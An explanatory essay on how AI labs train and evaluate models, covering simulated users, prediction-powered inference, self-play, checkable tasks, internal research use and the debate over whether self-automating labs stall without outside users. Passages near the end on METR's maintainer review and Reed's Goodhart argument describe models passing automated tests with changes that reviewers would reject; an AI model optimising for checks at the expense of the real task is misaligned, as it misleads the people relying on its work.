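In Suh and colleagues' study, simulated users trained on logs gave the better training. But UserLM, a log-trained simulator, scored 62.0 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used to compare simulators with human customers, while GPT-4o scored 71.2. If resembling people more closely made a simulator better for training, UserLM should have scored higher than GPT-4o.

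This is partly because the two studies used different log-trained users. Suh and colleagues' was nearly twice the size of UserLM, started from a model that could already follow instructions, and was given a real first message. But the tasks probably matter more, because UserLM is far more convincing in ordinary chat. When Naous and colleagues ran its opening messages through a program that detects AI writing, the program rated them 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM was also much better at predicting when people would end a conversation.

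UserLM was trained on short summaries that deliberately left out details so that it would learn to supply them itself, but a customer-service script fixes the details in advance. On Zhou and colleagues' measure of how much information users give and when, UserLM scored 50.8 and GPT-4o scored 84.4. The two scored almost the same on style, and UserLM reacted to errors more like people do, scoring 80.0 against GPT-4o's 72.4. UserLM's low overall score therefore comes largely from handling the script badly, and a chat about a blog post hardly requires that skill. Suh and colleagues likewise expect that a simulator trained on WildChat would struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

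Zhou and colleagues' index of how closely simulated users resemble real ones compares only averages, but an assistant in training needs to meet the range of things people do. A simulator that always played the same typical customer could score well and be poor practice. Another could be too rude overall and still present the assistant with most of the situations it will meet.

Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulated users resembled real ones with the WildBench scores of the assistants trained with them. The assistants' ranking roughly matched their simulators' ranking on closeness in meaning to what the person really wrote, realistic spread of message lengths, and stopping at the right time. It did not match their ranking on average word length or use of capital letters. With so few simulators, some of these patterns could be due to chance. But they make sense,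 because an assistant has to respond to what a user means and gains little from seeing a request in lower case.

Simulators could also be judged by whether people mistake their messages for a real user's. *MIMESIS* and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) both train simulators to behave more like people, and the second had 360 participants try to pick out the real user's message from a pair. But a simulator might pass that test by writing safe, ordinary messages that an assistant learns very little from. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulators with people working on their own projects, and one of the *MIMESIS* models came last. Even so, agents trained with a *MIMESIS* simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5.

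A difficult simulated user isn't necessarily realistic or useful. Naous and colleagues simulated conversations about 65 mathematics and coding problems, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant's average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted the same problems. UserLM gave the assistant only about 76% of the information in the original problem, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. In 43.8% of conversations, it also added requirements that weren't in the original problem, such as asking for the function to be called "rabbit". Real people also leave things out and change their minds, but if UserLM does so more often, some of the assistant's failures are due to the simulator.

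Nobody has yet trained a customer-service agent with a simulated user trained on conversation logs, then tested the agent on real customers. That experiment would be the direct way to settle the puzzle. The conversations Zhou and colleagues collected from 451 participants could provide the first training data for such a simulator.

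## Can reasoning reveal facts about users that nobody has observed?

Simulated users have mostly worked better when developers built them from records of real people, such as first messages, customer profiles or whole conversations. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing can reveal about another, offers a general reason. Let W be some fact about users that a developer wants to know, D all the data that went into a simulator, and S whatever the simulator produces. If the simulator has no other contact with users, then

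I(S; W) ≤ I(D; W).

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This rule, called the data processing inequality, means that the simulator's output can't carry more information about W than its data did, however it processes that data.

Suppose a coding assistant has always edited files straight away, and its developer wonders whether users would rather see a plan first. The developer considers two possible populations, one in which 80% of users would prefer a plan and one in which 20% would. The assistant never offered a plan, so assume that both populations would have left the same logs. If the developer has no other reason to favour either, each has a 50% chance of being the real one. A simulator built from the logs might predict that 70% of users want a plan. But it would make the same prediction whichever population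 was real, so the chance stays at 50% however many times the developer runs it.

Five real users could be nearly enough to tell which population they come from. A user who wants a plan is four times as likely in the first population as in the second, and a user who doesn't want one is four times as likely in the second. If four of the five want a plan, the odds in favour of the first population are 4⁴ / 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%.

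The example is extreme because the data contain nothing about the question. Real logs would probably include a few people typing "wait, tell me what you're going to do first". Language models are also trained on forums where programmers complain about other tools, and on books about how people work together. The inequality limits what a simulator can reveal, but that limit may be high. The inequality also applies to human designers, whose data are everything they have seen and read.

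### What computation can add

The inequality treats a fact as known once the data imply it, however long it would take to work out. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the usual theory a poor guide to what a learner with limited computing power can gain. Their main example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, both short, and saw no human games. By the standard measures it gained almost no information, yet the trained program is more useful than the rules to anyone who wants to win at chess.

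Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the computing limit into account. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term, which they call epiplexity, is the length of the program and represents the structure a learner can extract from the data. The second is the average number of bits still needed to describe the data X with the program's help, and represents what still looks random to the learner.

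One test of this idea used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a simple rule. A language model had to predict the row 48 steps after the starting row it was given. It learned the pattern quickly with one rule, made no progress with another, and kept improving with more computation on a third. The rules are about equally simple, so the differences come from what the computation produces.

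A developer's data may likewise imply much about users that nobody has worked out. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery and has to predict the culprit's name. The model must reason from the clues, even though the author may have picked the murderer before writing them. Similarly, to predict an annoyed programmer's next message, a model may have to work out what the programmer wanted, which isn't written in the log.

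But the rules of chess determine which moves win, and nothing in the coding assistant's logs determines whether people want a plan. If H stands for uncertainty, then even a simulator with unlimited computing is left with

H(W | D) = H(W) − I(D; W).

This is zero for a chess position, but for the plan it is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and no amount of thought changes it. Finzi and colleagues also point out that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will help with a particular task.

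Some user needs follow from known facts. Some people can't tell red from green, so an editor that distinguishes errors from correct code only by those colours won't show them where the errors are. One and a half may appear as 1,5 in a German spreadsheet, and an import tool built for decimal points will misread it. Nobody has to watch a user to discover either problem, and an AI system could check a product for thousands of similar problems.

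Other facts are matters of taste or degree. Reasoning can show that too many clarifying questions will irritate people, but not whether the limit is two or five. It can show that a slow reply will drive some customers away, but not how many. Most product decisions involve both kinds of fact.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

Reed makes a stronger claim about tastes. He argues that the data a developer would need about a market "just don't exist anywhere yet" and won't until people meet the product, so learning faster from data wouldn't help. He attributes this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, says he isn't sure he fully understands it, and adds in a footnote that Ludwig von Mises made it first.

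Hayek made a different point in his best-known essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty, which requires knowing things a planner doesn't, such as which ship has room this week. If a single mind had all this knowledge and also knew what everyone wanted, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". So the essay is about knowledge that people already have, and the difficulty is getting it to whoever decides.

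A chatbot partly solves that problem, because its users type in the particulars of their own case. Hayek thought that local knowledge couldn't reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump different cases together. His remedy was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", and an assistant can do something similar by asking whether the programmer wants the whole module rewritten or just a two-line fix. It can do this without having learned that programmer's wishes in training, as long as it has learned when to ask. The CollabLLM experiment suggests that an assistant can learn this from role-played users.

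Mises offers Reed little more support. In his 1920 essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, he argued that people who know what they want can value the things they consume, such as tea or coffee. But once production gets complicated, they have trouble valuing the goods used to make other goods, such as a railway line.

Hayek came much closer to Reed's claim in a later lecture, given in 1968 and published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He described competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including "which things are goods". *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates Hayek's idea that markets use knowledge people already have from his idea that markets create new knowledge through innovation, and Reed's argument depends on the second idea.

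People form some preferences only after trying a product, as some Google users did when Allcott and colleagues paid them to try Bing. Those preferences may still be predictable before they form, if existing data on how people reacted to similar things are informative about the new reaction. For example, a developer can know today that someone who has never seen a new backup program will be furious if it deletes their photographs.

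Even Hayek thought economic theory could predict the general pattern of a market's results, though not particular events, and he accepted rules of thumb when information is short. He also thought nobody could test how well competition discovers facts, because nobody knows the facts beforehand. Forecasts are easier to test, because a developer can write one down, run the experiment and compare the forecast with the result. Models made useful forecasts in Vivalt's economic trials and Shopify's online shops, though the Shopify simulation relied on visitor records. Useful prediction is therefore possible even though Reed's argument rules out certainty.

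His argument is more convincing when each prediction has to build on the last. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finds that his plans have almost no predictive value after five minutes. If a plan depends on predicting 20 reactions in a row, and each prediction is 90% reliable, the plan has about a 12% chance of holding. A developer can avoid much of this accumulated error by checking with real people after each step.

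Reactions are also hard to predict when they depend on each other. A messaging app is worth having if your friends have it, and whether they do may depend on who happened to join in the first week. A trial with a few dozen strangers wouldn't predict who will adopt the app any better than a simulation would. Reed also says the tasks people need done may shift as AI spreads through the economy. If they do, a correct answer about what users need will go out of date, and the developer will have to keep observing them.

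### How a few real users correct many simulated ones

A developer can combine real and simulated users. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a small set of real measurements and a much larger set of a model's predictions. Its margins of error are valid however bad the model is.

Suppose a company wants to know what rating out of 10 its customers would give a new feature. It simulates 100,000 customers, whose average rating is 8.0. It also asks 1,000 real customers, who give an average of 6.9, and simulates those same 1,000 people, who give 8.2. The simulated ratings for those 1,000 were 1.3 points too high, so the company subtracts 1.3 from 8.0 and estimates that its customers overall would give 6.7. This is slightly below 6.9 because the simulation suggests that the 1,000 people it asked would rate the feature slightly higher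 than customers in general.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the general form for an average:

estimate = Ȳ − λ(F̄ₙ − F̄_N).

Ȳ is the average of the n real answers, F̄ₙ is the simulator's average for the same n people, and F̄_N is its average for the N others. The example used λ = 1. A smaller λ is better when the simulator is less accurate, and λ = 0 ignores the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that adding simulated answers doesn't make the estimate less precise.

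The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n.

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F), where it equals Var(Y)(1 − ρ²) / n. Here ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and the simulator's answers for the same people. So combining n real answers with the simulator's answers gives an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) real answers alone would give.

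| Correlation ρ | 10 real answers are worth | 1,000 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.35 | 11 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1,330 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 2,780 |
| 0.95 | 103 | 10,260 |

In this method, simulated users help more when a company already has many answers from real users. A mediocre simulator adds very little to ten real answers, but adds the equivalent of several hundred more to a thousand.

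Actual gains have been small so far. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human decisions worth at most 11,275. For a simple average, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Two large social surveys gained up to 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a better result with a related method, which in one setting was worth nearly 50% more participants. That would take a correlation of about 0.58. (The 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found doesn't belong in this formula, because it compares the average effects of whole experiments. Differences between individuals largely cancel out in an average.)

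Better models will probably raise these figures, but only up to a point, because people's answers change from one fortnight to the next and no simulator can predict those changes. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations built from long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

The method may be more useful for grading an assistant's work. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among the method's natural uses, because human ratings of whether an answer is helpful or factual cost much more than a model's. A developer could have a model grade 100,000 conversations and pay people to grade 1,000 of them. People agree more about whether an answer is factually correct than about whether they like it, so the correlation between the model's grades and theirs should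 be higher.

It can also shorten A/B tests, though not by much at realistic correlations. The shop that needed 122,000 visitors for each version would still need about 91,500 if its simulator's predictions of who would buy correlated at 0.5 with actual purchases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planners who count predictions as real answers will recruit too few people.

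The real people also have to come from the same population as the simulated ones, or the developer has to reweight their answers to match. If a company corrects its simulator with answers from 1,000 employees, the results will reflect what its employees think, which may differ from what its users think. The method also only corrects answers to questions that the developer has thought of asking.

### With no real answers

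Without answers from real customers, the company in the example can't discover that its simulator is 1.3 points too generous. It sees an average of 8.0 from 100,000 simulated customers, with a tiny margin of error. Simulating another 100,000 would shrink that margin but wouldn't bring the average closer to the real one, 6.7.

High accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the estimates based on them were off by about 30%. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 40% of the time. Estimates go wrong in this way when the labelling errors are correlated with whatever is being compared. For example, a simulator that rates anything new slightly too highly will be biased toward every new version of a product.

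Simulators seem to find effects too readily. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, covering 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a company used a simulator with those rates to screen 100 product ideas, 10 of which would work. About 8 of the good ideas would pass, along with about 75 of the other 90. About 10% of the ideas that passed would work, roughly the same share as before the screening.

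Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measured what simulated answers are worth on their own. They built confidence intervals from simulated answers to survey questions that many people had also answered, and increased the number of simulated answers per question until the intervals missed the real averages too often. In their illustration, the true average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be much use, and by about 18 it no longer contains 0.4.

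The largest safe number, adjusted for the width of the intervals, is roughly how many real people the model can stand in for. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. When the models had to imitate pupils answering school mathematics questions, each was worth about 20 people or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and a poll of 20 has one of about 22. None of the models was a leading one from 2026, so newer models may be worth more. But better general ability doesn't guarantee this, since GPT-3.5 Turbo came third, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini.

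Huang and colleagues' method is some help to a developer with no real answers to a new question. The developer can use real answers to similar past questions to measure how far off the simulator usually is, and so put a realistic margin of error on its answer to the new one, but can't tell whether that answer is too high or too low. The new question also has to resemble the old ones. Another survey question about health policy probably does, but a question about a kind of product that nobody has used, which is the case Reed has in mind, may not.

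The developer could also ask some people. A sample of 58 is small, and Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online to compare assistants that had no customers. The information argument shows that a developer needs some contact with people to learn facts its data don't contain, but not that the contact has to come through a product with millions of users.

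## What can a lab improve without outside users?

For some tasks, a developer needs no facts about users at all. A chess program has to win, and the rules of chess determine who has won. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, relied on this when it learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network looked at a position and produced a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program used these guesses to search through likely continuations, which gave it a better set of probabilities, π. It chose its move from those and carried on until the game ended with a result z. Training adjusted the network to reduce

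(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first part shrinks as the network predicts the results more accurately, and the second shrinks as its move predictions get closer to what the search found. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The improved network then played new games against itself, so its opponent got stronger at the same pace.

A chess program that learns by playing itself doesn't need a person to judge its moves. It learns from the move probabilities its own search produces and from the result of each game, which the rules determine. Forethought points out that the same learning algorithm also mastered Go.

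There is no rule for deciding which of two chatbots has won a conversation. For language models, labs therefore rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, where an automatic test, rather than a customer, checks whether the model has solved a problem.

The tasks can be harder than any the developer could solve, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers and check a model's attempt to recover them from the product.

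### Progress on checkable tasks by late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%, and the software vendor Vellum reprinted the exact figure.)

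OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain its models' scores, at least not the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of the problems OpenAI could see, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

A checker can also mark an answer that nobody knew beforehand. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones when their input is random. The company's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Lean, a program that checks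 every step of a mathematical argument, accepted the proof.

People still had a small part in checking the proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis published. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct. Checking it required mathematicians rather than customers. The company's chief executive says results in physics are harder to check because someone has to confirm a computed result by experiment.

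METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

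Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but they started further behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

None of this shows how a lab without customers would have done, because the companies behind these models have many customers. They may have learned from those customers which programming tasks to train their models on. It's harder to see how customers could have contributed to a proof about quantum computing, beyond providing money for the computers.

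### Many attempts from the same start

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable for models to learn it quickly. By this he means that a lab can run many attempts in parallel from exactly the same start, which lets the algorithm compare them. He considers this an underrated reason why models learned to operate a computer more slowly than they learned to code, even though it is easy to check whether they ordered the right item from a shop. Other likely reasons include a shortage of good training data with images.

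Coding meets both conditions. A lab can copy a software project a thousand times, remove the same feature from each copy and have agents try to rebuild it. It can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, so it has to build copies of shops, email programs and office software. This currently takes a lot of human work. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies themselves. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the new leader in computer and browser use, so progress there may already be speeding up.

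A court case also ends in a clear result, but it may take years, and a losing lawyer can't rerun the trial with a different opening argument. A lab could run thousands of mock trials with a simulated judge. The model would learn what persuades the simulated judge, which helps only if real judges respond the same way.

Elections are harder to learn from, even though officials count every vote. Suppose a tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a campaign would need 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 elections with the tactic and another 1,600 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By then the voters, the issues and the opponents' tactics would all have changed. More users wouldn't solve this problem, because a lab with a billion customers still sees each election only once. The lab would need a model that can learn a lot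 from a few cases, as experienced campaigners do.

A model might also learn to simulate a situation and practise in the simulation. EfficientZero, a successor to AlphaZero, did this for Atari games. Patel says it would probably beat a human novice after each had played a new game for two hours, because it simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one. He suggests that language models could similarly write their own practice environments from what they see at work, but calls this speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a board game.

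### From customer to contractor

When no rule or program can check an AI system's output, a lab can pay people to judge it. Forethought cites Project Mercury, in which OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has also moved from crowdworkers towards experts with credentials.

A lab without outside users can still have people help train its models, but they contribute different things than users would. A former banker, for example, can show a model how to build a good forecast, which many customers who want forecasts couldn't do. But the banker works on whatever tasks the lab sets, so the lab doesn't find out which tasks it forgot. The banker also loses nothing if a forecast made up as a training example turns out to be wrong.

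Environments copied from real software need people less often. The startup Mechanize builds difficult ones from existing systems, and Cursor does something similar when it deletes a feature from a working program for its model Composer to rebuild. A model can practise in the same environment millions of times without more human work. It is still learning from past human judgments about users, though, since the deleted feature existed only because a programmer thought somebody wanted it.

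People also still do much of the work of building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of their attempts to create them, according to a summary of the company's figures by the Russian site iXBT (2026). If agents improve at this, a lab could make new environments much faster, but it would still have to decide which ones were worth making.

An AI judge is the substitute that comes closest to removing people. It is a language model that marks work against a rubric (a list of things a good answer should contain). Forethought expects AI systems to write the rubrics too. But the judge learned its standards from people's writing and ratings, and it can be wrong about what people want. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. AI judges also found a clear improvement in one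 of Suh and colleagues' assistants where people found none. To catch such errors, a lab has to show some of the work to people, although a few hundred recruits may be enough.

Experts will also become less useful as models overtake them. A lab can't pay a banker to demonstrate better work than any banker has done, so it would have to get better examples by letting the model think for longer or by setting it problems whose answers the lab can check. Forethought expects this to be harder than buying expertise, but possible.

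### The laboratory as its own customer

A company that builds coding and research tools also employs people who need them. When an agent ruins an experiment at an AI lab, the affected researcher works at the same lab as the people who trained it. Forethought makes this point about AI research in general. A lab can watch real work, see exactly where a model fails and design training for that failure without releasing anything.

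Much of AI research also meets both conditions for practice without users. A small experiment produces a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts unseen text, and a lab can run it hundreds of times from the same data and starting weights. Outside users therefore matter less here than in almost any other kind of work. The exceptions are the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat often, and the choice of research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong.

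OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how much the company's researchers use its agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to iXBT. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. These are only stated preferences, since employees don't pay for the agents, but few customers are as well informed about what they would be giving up.

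The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise.

An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited most of the key ideas to people. So the agents' internal users supply direction as well as feedback.

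The task length at which agents succeed half the time is 27 hours on METR's tasks but roughly two hours at OpenAI, based on a 46% success rate there on tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison for the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

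Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That could account for most of the gap at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. The rest is probably because real work is less tidy than a benchmark, even inside the companies that know their models best. Outside users wouldn't necessarily help with that, because the lab already has untidy work of its own.

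Anthropic is the clearest case of internal use speeding up research. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company now improves its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, used mostly to assist human researchers.

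The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Their usefulness in research therefore did not depend on the public trying them first. But Anthropic could still draw on what it had learned from customers of earlier models, and METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, where customers should matter least.

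Employees are a poor substitute for most other users. Tencent's code-completion model learned from the company's own developers and improved for outside customers too, but those customers were also programmers. An AI laboratory employs many people who can spot a badly organised training script, but very few who can judge a model's help with running a dental practice.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

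Even for code, an automatic check may give a different result from a person's review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Each problem comes with automatic tests that check whether a model's fix works. METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

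The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

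Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude 4 Opus passed the maintainers' review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality.

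The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different solution that works may still fail. This seems to be less common in SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

This is good evidence that test results overstate how useful a model is, but it doesn't show that outside users are the remedy. The models had one attempt and no review comments, while human programmers usually revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Maintainers are also experts a lab can hire, as METR did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better.

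When maintainers reviewed changes that their own projects had once accepted, they approved only 68% of them, so acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing. A laboratory can train a model to follow a project's written conventions, but it can't write a test for preferences that differ between maintainers.

### From code to software that people use

Developers may also write more code without producing much more software that people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

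| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes. In their model, AI output A and human effort H combine roughly like this, if both matter equally at first:

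Y = [(A^ρ + H^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ).

The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25 (ρ = −3), so AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If AI output (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling A raises Y by 21%. Even unlimited AI output raises Y by only 26% at that stage, because the reviewers can't keep up.

The results were weaker still among the people the software was for. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The data don't show whether the apps were worse or people need more time to find them.

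If the extra apps were worse, their makers probably needed to know more about what people wanted, but that knowledge would have helped much less if people hadn't found the apps yet. Either way, the main delay before release was human review, which a lab could speed up without customers if its models became good enough reviewers.

The study also leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, which includes most of what AI researchers write. A tool that halves the time an experiment takes is worth having even if its only users are fifty people at the lab that made it.

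## Would an AI company that automates its own research stall without users?

AI research depends so little on outside users that a company could automate it first and leave other skills until later. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, this is roughly what the labs intend to do. Their models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and the labs hope automated researchers will solve this problem.

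Reed expects the plan to stall. He thinks a data centre full of AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would raise its scores on its own tests without learning to cure Alzheimer's or run a large company. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data shortages, thinks those researchers would build an AI that learns much faster and could then learn most other jobs within about a year.

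### Reed's five steps

Reed observes that models get good at whatever they practise, so a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to work as a lawyer. He says an engineer at Mechanize spends a week building each practice environment, to fix one failure that somebody has noticed in a leading model. Patel estimates that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes. He mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

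This may reflect current training methods more than learning in general. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and that the models then proved useful in many other fields.

Reed then argues that most work leaves no record a model could practise on. Code is an exception, because programs are text and the internet is full of them. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, getting models to code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours is five million people each working 2,000 hours for a year.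 Reed thinks most other kinds of work are in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

The third step is that better sample efficiency can't help where there is no data. That is true, but few jobs produce no data at all. A law firm keeps its drafts along with the partners' corrections, and a hospital keeps notes on what it did and how the patient fared. An AI company can't read most of these records, but they exist, and it might be able to buy access.

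Fourth, Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. He argues that a laboratory's AI can't measure whether the next model is better at a skill if it has never had real access to that skill. He asks how Claude 8 could determine, from only the score on a test of becoming president, that it had made Claude 9 more likely to win the American presidency. His essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. His evidence is METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass a benchmark's tests. He also believes some of the data can't exist until a market produces it. This claim is stronger for chains of reactions than for single reactions.

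Reed concludes that outside coding and a few similar fields, a model will become superhuman only after companies have put it to work in the economy. Reed qualifies this considerably in a footnote, saying that an AI company could instead build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this would be slow and expensive enough to limit the speed of progress anyway. But those workers wouldn't be users. So even if all five steps are right, the company needs contact with real work, and customers are only one way of getting it.

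### Copies that learn on the job

Reed's essay builds on Patel's idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, but it is how people teach language models, which don't retain a session's lessons after it ends.

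If a model could keep what it learned, its copies could take jobs throughout the economy and pool their lessons. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without further progress in algorithms. In December 2025, Patel added a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could bring back what they have learned and the company could train a central model on all of it.

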